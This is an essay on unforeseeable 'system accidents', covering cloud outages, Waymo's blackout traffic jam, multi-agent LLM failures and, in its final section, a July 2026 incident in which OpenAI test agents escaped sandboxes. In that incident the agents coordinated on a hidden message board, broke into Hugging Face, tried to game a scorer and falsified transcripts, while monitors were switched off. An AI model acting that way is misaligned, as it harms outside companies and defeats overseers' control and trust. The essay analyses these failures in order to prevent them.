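Changes that make a service more efficient often also make it vulnerable. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, a store of recent answers, that answers 90 percent of requests lets the service handle 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

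"Metastable Failures in the Wild" found 21 metastable failures, in which an overload sustains itself after its trigger is gone, in hundreds of public incident reports. Some are only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Where the duration was known, it was most often four to ten hours, and one failure at IBM lasted over three days. At least four of the fifteen major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. Companies publish reports mainly on severe outages, so these figures don't show how often a small overload sustains itself for a few minutes and then clears.

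The researchers also had inside information on a case at Twitter. Engineers had deliberately raised the load on a well-tuned service to test it on a busy day. Queued requests filled the computers' memory, and the routine that frees unused memory had to work harder. This slowed every request, which lengthened the queue and filled more memory. Operators cut the load to more than 20 percent below its pre-peak level, but the share of successful requests kept falling until they restarted the service. According to Huang and colleagues, similar incidents happened many times, and engineers responded to whatever looked abnormal by speeding up other services, adjusting memory settings or adding servers. These changes made the service less vulnerable but did not remove the feedback loop.

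Bronson and colleagues overstated this slightly when they wrote that these failures appear as "black swan events", meaning that nothing in the past points to them. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, objected that people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Researchers have since begun to forecast these failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simple model for the same purpose. An engineer can therefore learn that a service is vulnerable without knowing what will trigger a failure. But the engineer must first suspect that a loop exists, and then model it. AWS already tested EC2 at large scale, but it had no test for renewing the leases of a whole region at once.

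### Strange interactions or careless mistakes

Hochstein belongs to a group of practitioners influenced by resilience engineering, the study of how people and systems adapt to disturbances that nobody planned for. They think incidents come from unexpected interactions between components, which makes the search for a root cause misleading. In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, a post on Surfing Complexity, he argues that a running service is always full of defects, much as Cook argued about hospitals, so a defect alone can't bring it down. He therefore warns against assuming that the way to make a service reliable is to find and fix its defective parts. In another post on the site, he wrote that companies like to make one team accountable for repairs, so they tend to blame one service even when the problem was how several services interacted.

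The best evidence on the other side comes from Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used programs for storing or processing data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. They studied the code, the logs and the developers' discussions, and reproduced 73 of the failures. Of the 198, they classed 48 as catastrophic because most or all users lost access or data.

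These programs are supposed to survive the failure of a computer or a network link. One part of the program signals an error, and another part, the error handler, is supposed to deal with it. In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the handler dealt badly with an error that was not itself fatal.

| What was wrong in the 48 catastrophic failures | Share |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
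| The handler shut everything down over a minor error | 8% |
| The developers had left the handler unfinished | 2% |
| The handler's logic was wrong whenever it ran | 23% |
| The handler had a more complex bug | 34% |
| The handling of errors was not at fault | 8% |

Anyone could have found the faults in the top three rows, 35 percent of the total, without understanding the program. One handler contained little more than a "TODO" note, and it took down a cluster of 4,000 computers. In another 23 percent, the handler was wrong whenever it ran. The study's main result is that simple tests of the handlers would have exposed the faults in both groups, which caused 58 percent of the catastrophes.

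Yuan and colleagues also showed that simple checks can find faults without the benefit of hindsight. They wrote a program, Aspirator, to look for the three crudest mistakes, and ran it on nine systems. It found 121 new bugs and 379 questionable practices, even though most of the systems' developers already used other automatic checkers. The researchers reported 171 of these cases, and developers confirmed or fixed 143. They also found five empty handlers in Aspirator itself.

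The study nevertheless partly supports Hochstein. Of the 198 failures, 77 percent required more than one event, such as somebody adding to a file and then a server starting, and in most of those the events had to happen in a particular order. Some of the complex bugs resemble the accidents in Perrow's book. In one, a computer with faulty memory reported that nearly every piece of data it read was corrupt. The central server accepted these reports without checking them and marked good data as lost for everyone.

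The two readings agree more than they seem to about how failures happen. An unusual series of events puts a service into an unusual state, and then a bad error handler turns a small error into a large one. Nobody can test every series of events, but HDFS had only 2,652 error handlers, and a tester can test each one by triggering an error without knowing what might cause it in real use. Engineers can therefore sometimes prevent accidents they could never have listed, which matters for Perrow's argument.

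Hochstein seems to have seen no conflict in 2014, when he reviewed *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* in a piece with the same title. He called the paper "a wonderful study" and urged engineers to put more effort into handling errors (Hochstein, 2014).

The remaining disagreement is partly due to the two sides looking at different failures. Yuan and colleagues drew theirs from databases in which developers record bugs and their fixes, so nearly every case was bound to involve a fault in the code. They did not study outages inside companies like Amazon. Hochstein mostly reads accounts of famous outages at companies that have already removed many of the simple faults, so he is bound to see stranger ones. Neither sample can show what share of all outages is preventable. Yuan and colleagues' percentages are also less precise than they look, because they are based on only 48 catastrophic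 failures, 21 of them in HBase.

Both readings can fit a single event, such as the November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites. The file that its software uses to tell bots from people normally had about 60 features, but it grew past the limit of 200. The code did not handle the error, so the program crashed. A simple test with an oversized file would have exposed the fault. But good and bad versions of the file were going out in turn, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, happened to go down as well, and engineers suspected an attack. The fault was much simpler than the one at AWS, but it still confused the engineers who had to find it.

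Hochstein asks readers not to assume that the programmer was sloppy, because people's decisions usually make sense given what they know at the time. Yuan and colleagues reported that many developers had left error handlers empty because they believed the error could never happen, or had put off writing them to meet a deadline. Understanding those reasons can help prevent more empty handlers, but the existing one still needs to be fixed. If a company can take only one measure, it should probably test its handlers.

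### What operators do about it

One way operators keep faults from becoming outages is staged rollout. They put a change on a few machines, watch them, and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. In July 2025 Cloudflare was partway through moving to such a system when it made a faulty change through the old one, which applied changes everywhere at once. Its public DNS service was unreachable for 62 minutes. Staged rollout works best on faults that appear quickly and on a small scale. It would probably not have caught AWS's race condition, which needed unusual delays, and it can't reveal an overload that happens only when everyone is using the service.

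The usual remedy for overload is load shedding, in which the service refuses some requests so that it can answer the rest. Operators used it in more than half of the metastable failures that Huang and colleagues studied. AWS restricted requests for new servers for hours and lifted the limits gradually. It also delayed background work so that it could first handle requests that somebody was waiting on. AWS has since promised to limit incoming work automatically based on queue length, which should be faster than relying on a person. Operators may hesitate to start shedding load because it gives some users an error message when the service might have been able to help them. Load shedding is also sometimes not enough without a restart, as in the Twitter case.

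Fault injection means causing failures on purpose, such as cutting a network link or making a program return an error, to see whether the service copes. It is the most direct way to test backups, which otherwise sit unused until an emergency. But the developers of Hadoop, the family of software that includes HDFS and MapReduce, already had a fault injection tool, and Yuan and colleagues think the failures they studied are probably those it missed. Such tools usually start a program, give it ordinary work and then inject an error, but 38 percent of the failures happened only in programs that had been running for a long time. The researchers recommend starting from each error handler and working out how to reach it. Testing a live service also carries some risk, as Twitter's engineers found, although they had people watching when the service failed.

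After an outage, many companies write a postmortem, an account of the incident, its contributing factors and the planned repairs. A blameless postmortem does not seek to punish anyone, because engineers who fear punishment will leave out what they did. AWS requires a formal review after every outage and shares the lessons between its teams. It also promises a public summary of any outage with broad and significant effects, and keeps these summaries online for at least five years. Outsiders can learn from them even if they will never have the same race condition, much as airlines learn from one another's near misses. But each company decides how much to publish, and publishing more detail invites more criticism.

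A postmortem can also lead to bad repairs. Engineers naturally add an alert for whatever went wrong, but Howard warned that such alerts can overwhelm them in the next large outage. Hochstein praised Howard for explaining what had made the response difficult, but noted that the talk's lessons did not include designing services to make the next failure easier to diagnose. AWS did plan to test how EC2 recovers its leases. That test may prove more useful than the fix for the race condition, because many other faults could cause the leases to expire.

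## Do AI deployments have the properties that make accidents hard to foresee?

Perrow's critics thought he should have classified designs instead of whole industries, and their criticism applies even more to AI. The same language model can draft a letter that somebody reads before posting it, or change the settings of a company's servers overnight with nobody watching. The first use has plenty of slack, but the second may have almost none. AI therefore has no single place on Perrow's chart. Interactive complexity and tight coupling can each arise in the model, in the product built on it, in the organisation that runs the product, or in the interactions between many such products.

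### Inside the model

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, thought that many AI applications might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, partly because of how AI works internally. A language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little until the output is good. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, cite the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, an early large model, as a sign of complexity. Size alone doesn't make a system complex in Perrow's sense, but language models do fit his definition, because nobody planned how the parameters affect one another and people can observe most of those effects only indirectly. Maas adds that engineers can't prove how a neural network will behave, or test it in every situation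 it will meet.

A narrow task makes a model less complex in this sense, because engineers can test more of what it will encounter. Tools that explain a model's output may also help. But Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) warn in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that a wrong explanation can leave operators worse off than a message saying only that something has failed, much as conflicting gauges confused people at Three Mile Island.

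Most of the coupling that matters for safety lies outside the model, because a model only produces an output, which has no effect until a person or another program acts on it. There is also coupling inside the model. Early translation programs passed a sentence through several stages, and engineers could check it after each one. Bianchi and colleagues point out that a single network now does the whole job without such checkpoints.

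Bianchi and colleagues also added two properties to Perrow's pair. One is incompleteness: AI systems work only up to some level of accuracy and often do worse on unfamiliar inputs. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80 percent of the time. This unreliability sets AI systems apart from Perrow's cases, and it makes coinciding faults much more likely. Suppose an accident needs four independent faults at once. If each is present one time in a thousand, all four coincide one time in a trillion, but if each is present one time in twenty, they coincide one time in 160,000. An unreliable component also produces frequent small faults that the people and software around it have to handle.

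### Giving the model something to do

In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected this to change, and it did. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions to complete a task. Its harness is the software that gives it tools, permissions and instructions. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes agents moving rapidly into organisations' core business, such as a bank's loan approvals. Bianchi and colleagues also thought AI systems were too specialised to take on tasks outside their design. General-purpose agents have made that view outdated, which makes the essay's main worry more pressing.

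An agent that repairs software often takes more than 40 steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. If every step had a 1 percent chance of introducing an unnoticed error, a 40-step run would have a 33 percent chance of containing at least one. Checks that caught nine in ten of these errors would reduce that chance to 4 percent. The true figures will differ, because errors are not independent and agents sometimes correct themselves. Huo and colleagues note that a conventional program often stops where it fails, whereas an agent may continue from an early misunderstanding and deliver a wrong result many steps later.

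Each tool, memory store or outside document added to a product makes it more complex, while a harness that allows only a few actions in a fixed order makes it simpler. Safety features also add complexity. Maas warned that monitors and automatic cut-offs can fail quietly or react in unexpected ways, as AWS's protective mechanisms later did. He also warned that people come to trust automated systems and approve their requests out of habit, which makes human approval, the most obvious remedy, less effective.

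Coupling increases when an agent can act without approval, especially if nobody can undo the action. Maas made an exception for uses such as advice on prison sentences, where the surrounding institution moves slowly enough for somebody to spot an error. An agent that carries out its own decisions removes that delay, which is often why companies buy one. To restore some of the delay, Bianchi and colleagues suggested that a self-driving car run partly by a language model should ask the user to confirm each operation.

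Agents record each step they take, so engineers can again look for errors between the input and the result. In this respect, the situation is better than Bianchi and colleagues expected. But Huo and colleagues found that developers rarely turn those inspections into automatic tests. In open-source agent projects, only 7 or 8 percent of tests cover matters such as security, performance and resilience.

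### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a confirmation step like the one Bianchi and colleagues recommended, except that its cars asked a remote employee. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. In some cases, a car first asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company adopted this practice out of caution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

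In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that traffic signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above usual. The assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. but did not immediately cancel trips in progress, because its protocol was to take riders to their destinations.

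Over the day, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a car being unable to proceed without outside help. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96 percent of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives a less reassuring account. The first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Another car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency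 concedes that its records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

Each of Waymo's rules was sensible. A car should approach a dark intersection carefully, request help in uncertain cases, and wait for a response before driving on. Passengers should not have to get out partway through a trip. But the rules worked together only if few cars needed help at the same time.

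Suppose that 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours and that an assistant needs one minute to answer. On average fewer than seven assistants are busy, so a team of twenty is ample. Then a blackout makes each moving car ask once every ten minutes. Twenty assistants can answer 20 requests a minute, which is enough to keep only 200 cars moving. Once the queue has built up, the other 600 are stopped at any given moment, and each request waits about half an hour for an answer. These figures are invented. Waymo told a city hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, spread over Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The local transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars.

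The jam was a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. The confirmation step gave each car more slack, but it also made the whole fleet depend on one small group of people. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline for emergency services. The event that stopped the cars therefore also overloaded the city's means of getting them moved.

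Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. He suggested that somebody would have had to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. He also speculated that poor management of the queue could have made the delays compound, as retries do in an overloaded cloud service.

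### Could Waymo have foreseen it?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Smith considered the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that allowed for remote assistants being overwhelmed. There had also been a smaller warning on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

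This makes the power cut a doubtful example of a system accident, because outsiders had already described the weakness, even though an unplanned interaction caused the trouble and no single broken part explains it. Waymo's engineers had some reason to be confident, since the practice had worked in smaller outages and apparently for several hours of this one. But the queue never filled under those conditions. AWS's tests of EC2 had left a similar gap.

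Williams and Yampolskiy use the idea of practical drift to partly explain how organisations get into this position. Staff slowly depart from written procedures to work more efficiently, which causes little trouble until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate. At Waymo the procedure stayed the same while the fleet grew, but the effect was similar, because a safety assumption stopped being valid without anyone deciding to drop it. Regular reviews and rehearsals on a realistic scale can slow this process. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore recommend studying the properties of the system around an AI before it fails, instead of looking for a root cause afterwards.

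Competition can make it harder for an organisation to foresee accidents. Maas expected companies to withhold details of incidents for fear of revealing how their systems work, and to ignore small anomalies when a deadline was near. Waymo at first claimed that its figures for stopped cars were confidential, but later published the total. It also told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that regulators needed to address, which is hard to reconcile with the 40-minute delay to an ambulance.

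By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there would make fewer requests. Both are good fixes for a power cut. But on 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars stalled in traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco, and several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). KQED (2026) reported that more than 30 were stuck in the show's only parking area. The mayor wrote that manual overrides for emergency workers had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The trigger was new, but many identical cars had again run into the same difficulty at once.

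### When agents meet

The other property Bianchi and colleagues added is availability. Few organisations can build a reactor, but anyone with a decent computer can download a model and connect it to something. If thousands of organisations run agents that affect one another, the good habits of a few high-reliability organisations will not be enough to prevent accidents.

Dan Hendrycks (2024) makes the most general version of this argument in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*. He treats both AI systems and the societies that use them as complex systems, which behave in surprising ways that nobody can work out by examining the parts in isolation. The Waymo queue is an example, because an engineer could have tested one car for years without discovering it. Hendrycks adds that attempts to improve a complex system often have unintended side effects. But cities and economies are complex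 systems too, and most of their surprises are small. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect surprises from AI but doesn't show how bad they will be, which depends on coupling and on what the AI controls.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence on how groups of agents fail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied teams of language-model agents built with seven frameworks. They closely read 150 records of these teams at work to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, called MAST, then used a language model to apply the list to more than 1,600 records.

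| Group of failures | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating a step, losing the conversation's history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Ignoring another agent's input, not asking for clarification |
| Checking the result | 24% | Stopping too early, inadequate checks |

Most of these are recognisable lapses, and the researchers improved some teams by redesigning them. They also noted that teams often did little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks, so a developer can sometimes avoid the extra complexity. The study used GPT-4-generation models, so its percentages are a poor guide to current agents. It also counted failed tasks, most of which harm nobody, so it can't show how often agents cause accidents.

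Missing checks seem to matter most. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found that verification failures strongly predicted task failure, but repeated steps did not. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 percent of its successful runs and 59 percent of its failed ones. The finding about verification resembles what Yuan and colleagues found about error handlers.

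*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases of an error spreading through a team of agents. In one team, each agent passed its work to the next, and the last ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. In another, the agents criticised one another's answers, and a correct minority gave way to the majority. The paper concludes that it appears feasible to predict a team's most likely kind of failure from how the team is arranged. That would be evidence against the idea that these interactions are unforeseeable, but so far it comes from a small experiment.

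A developer who checks every agent separately can still miss such failures. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues, much as Leveson did, that checks on components can't replace a check on the whole. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looked at agents that serve different people and keep information private. Some of their failures are not in MAST because they arise only when agents serve different people. Other failures, such as losing a shared history, do not occur in this setting. A company that tests only its own team of agents would therefore not see what happens when its purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's.

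### Is the coupling a choice?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, a sense unrelated to Perrow's "normal accidents". They argue that new models may appear quickly, but organisations take years or decades to rebuild their work around a technology, and move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. People also decide what an AI system can access, and can limit its permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. In Perrow's terms, designers choose how tightly to couple AI to other systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect commercial pressure to favour safety in many industries, citing self-driving cars, where careful companies have outlasted careless ones.

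Waymo's history supports much of this. The company expanded over many years, its crash record compares well with that of human drivers, and within six weeks of the power cut it had changed how its cars requested help. Using AI had not required Waymo to make its cars wait in the road.

But gradual growth did not give Waymo the warning that Narayanan and Kapoor might have hoped for. Fortune reported that the company was on course for more than 14 million rides in 2025, more than triple the previous year's total. Waymo would not have seen in any particular week of that growth that the old rule was no longer safe, because the rule failed only when a large fleet and a large blackout coincided. Slow deployment therefore helps only if someone keeps testing whether earlier assumptions still hold.

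Agents are also spreading faster than the essay's comparison with electricity suggests, at least in software. Huo and colleagues describe firms that automate one part of a workflow at a time without studying the effect on the rest. Nobody chooses how tightly the whole system is coupled, even though each firm makes that choice for its own part. Sometimes the people at risk have no choice. San Francisco's fire crews, for example, had to deal with the stopped robotaxis, which the state regulates and the city can't.

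Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that people can choose to loosen much of the coupling in AI products, a point that Maas and Bianchi et al. underrate. A reactor core stays hot after shutdown whatever its managers decide, but much of the coupling in AI products comes from a wish to save time. A bank, for example, can have an agent prepare a loan decision and then wait an hour before putting it into effect. Adding a delay is harder in trading, cyber defence and war, where speed is the main advantage. Maas thought the danger was greatest in these fields, because an operator who adds a delay may lose to a rival who does not.

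## Was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 a system accident?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Commentators disagreed about whether it was a system accident of the kind Perrow described or the result of carelessness. The answer depends on what people at OpenAI could have anticipated, and most of the evidence about that comes from OpenAI.

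### From the first note to the alert

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of secret data, called the flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. In its technical report, OpenAI described this as partly a safety measure, because Artifactory fetched packages from the internet so that the sandboxes did not have to.

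The first time OpenAI knows of an agent writing a file of its own to Artifactory was on 20 April. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, so Artifactory became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. They didn't have to hack anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly with help from the notes. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

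On 26 June agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and a security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call team still advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. Staff investigated, found signs of a break-in, revoked the agents' logins, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

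By the end of the following day, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new board. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins publicly visible online and shared them. On 11 July, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

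OpenAI later allowed two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the number of agents on the new board as about 1,200. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

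Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a second security alert, about odd activity inside OpenAI's network, led staff to investigate. A day later they found evidence that the break-in at Hugging Face had come from their own test. The alert came 90 days after the first file, 54 days after agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, and eight days after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers.

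### The contributing factors

The sandboxes were less separate than they looked, because they all shared one service, Artifactory. METR points out that Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another, so agents could see that others were installing packages even before any of them left a note. The message board then let them pool what they learned. If one agent in 1,000 would find a way out by itself, about ten of 10,000 isolated agents would get out. If the agents share a message board, one success may be enough to let all 10,000 out.

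Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had not been solved by any model before the incident, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A few of these may be very hard rather than impossible, but METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved, an internal research model, to be persistent. It let some agents reason at far greater length than its products allow, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the board.

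The attack was pointless. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and OpenAI confirms that its own version of the scoring program never checked how they had obtained it. But some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym online and concluded that the program would check. METR's researchers think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions.

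Training had rewarded shortcuts. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original, and the agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. When OpenAI reviewed old records after the incident, it found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised messaging between agents had also increased.

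OpenAI says only that rewarding cheating during training may have contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of this idea. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside companies. It had not behaved nearly as badly before this training. The researchers already knew about the events they were simulating, but the result makes the link between rewarded cheating and later break-ins much more plausible.

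OpenAI has automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning and might have raised the alarm. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding, but not on these tests. It had also switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, since a test with filters would partly measure the filters. That reason does not apply to monitors, which can alert somebody without interfering with the agent. OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its methods for spotting this behaviour. Somebody also has to act on an alert, and nobody stopped the test after the alert on 27 June.

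Finally, people did not pass on what they had seen. One team saw the message board in late May, and on-call staff found it in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed or what it meant. They repaired Artifactory after the break-in but did not deal with the large group of agents working together to get out.

OpenAI chose which factors to list, and nobody outside the company has checked what it says about its staff. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, criticise the limits of the independent inquiry, in which three researchers had six days and could examine only the dates OpenAI chose. The company's handling of the warnings was outside their remit. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the instructions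 it gave the agents. OpenAI's admissions are probably true, because they are embarrassing enough that it had little reason to invent them. The most important gap in its account is that it does not explain why the team that saw the board in May failed to alert the people who could have acted.

### What had anyone anticipated?

Perrow defines a system accident as one in which several failures interact in a way the designers had not anticipated. OpenAI called the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to his definition. But people already knew a good deal about each of the factors involved.

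| Contributing factor | What people knew before the break-in | Anticipated? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service | Staff had seen agents use it as a message board in May and June | Not at first, but known by July |
| Unsolvable tasks | ExploitGym's creators had said that some might be impossible | Yes |
| Rewarded shortcuts | OpenAI had studied the problem for a decade, but had not measured its growth in this training run | In general, but not its extent |
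| Monitors not running | OpenAI had chosen where to use them | Yes |
| Signs not passed on | Those who had seen the board did not alert the leaders of the July response | No |

This doesn't settle the matter, because familiar faults can still combine in unfamiliar ways, and at least two of these combinations seem to have surprised everyone. One involved the scorer, where a difference between a published description and OpenAI's own code gave hundreds of agents a reason to attack another company.

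The other combination is more worrying. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the board and the route to the internet already existed, and using them had sometimes earned a reward. When staff rebuilt Artifactory, they removed the messages but not what the model had learned from having a board. Agents running on that model built a new board within about two days of the tests resuming. Replacing a stuck valve normally removes the fault, but here the fault had effectively spread from the infrastructure to the model, where the people repairing Artifactory had no reason to look for it.

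Still, by 5 July staff at OpenAI had seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take over an internal service. They could not have known which undiscovered flaws the agents would use next, or that the victim would be Hugging Face, but they had good reason to expect another escape if the same kind of test resumed. Perrow's term "system accident" therefore fits the events of May better than the July break-in. A smaller version of the same event had preceded the break-in, as one had preceded Three Mile Island, and that precursor is one of the points against Perrow's account of Three Mile Island.

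Perrow's other condition, tight coupling, was mostly missing. OpenAI was testing a model it did not intend to release, so no customers were waiting, and it could have stopped the test for a month with little loss to anyone. Two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. Nothing in the technology required a quick restart either. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after it opened its investigation into the outage because it thought it had solved the problem.

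There was much less time once the agents were inside Hugging Face. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), the company's security software detected the attack but rated its severity too low to alert the on-call team. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face promises that serious signals will now reach someone within minutes, on any day.

Perrow's theory also assumes that faults combine by chance, but the faults in this incident did not. In a power plant, nearly all dangerous combinations of parts go unnoticed because nothing happens to trigger them. But OpenAI had set thousands of agents to search for weaknesses in software, and they kept trying combinations until one worked. Each flaw may have been hard to find, but with so many persistent agents looking, OpenAI should have expected them to find some, so "rare" is a poor description of what happened.

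### Accident, lapse or negligence?

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, accepts Perrow's label and treats the incident as a useful warning. It compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student released to measure the early internet. A bug made the worm spread out of control, and it disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. Within weeks, officials announced an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, although building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005. The think tank argues that an accident with no enemy behind it can warn institutions without doing much damage, and that they should study it to prepare for deliberate attacks.

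This explains why the incident could be useful, and why Hugging Face needed a better way to identify its attacker than waiting for the culprit to confess. But FAI published its piece nine days before OpenAI's technical report, so it could not consider the warnings that OpenAI had missed. If an accident would happen even under flawless management, nobody needs to ask whether the management was good. FAI also wrongly faults Perrow for overlooking that a society may decide to live with such accidents, since he said this about chemical plants and mining.

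Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, blames basic lapses in monitoring, alerting and the engineering of the harness. He recommends keeping an agent's activity records where the agent can't change them, and watching the network traffic of every sandbox. The first recommendation is sound, because agents falsified parts of some transcripts. The second is also sound, but OpenAI was already watching its network to some extent. Its security tool raised the June alert, and staff correctly identified the cause but let the test continue. Better monitoring would not have helped much without a rule about when to stop. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false.

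Haldar would examine the harness before blaming the model, and OpenAI's experiments partly support him. When OpenAI returned its models to the harness and instructions that customers use, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects to treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The events of early July support his objection, because staff closed the routes they knew about and the agents found others within days. OpenAI has moved partly towards this view. In September it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the incident primarily as a security issue, but had since realised that models were resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

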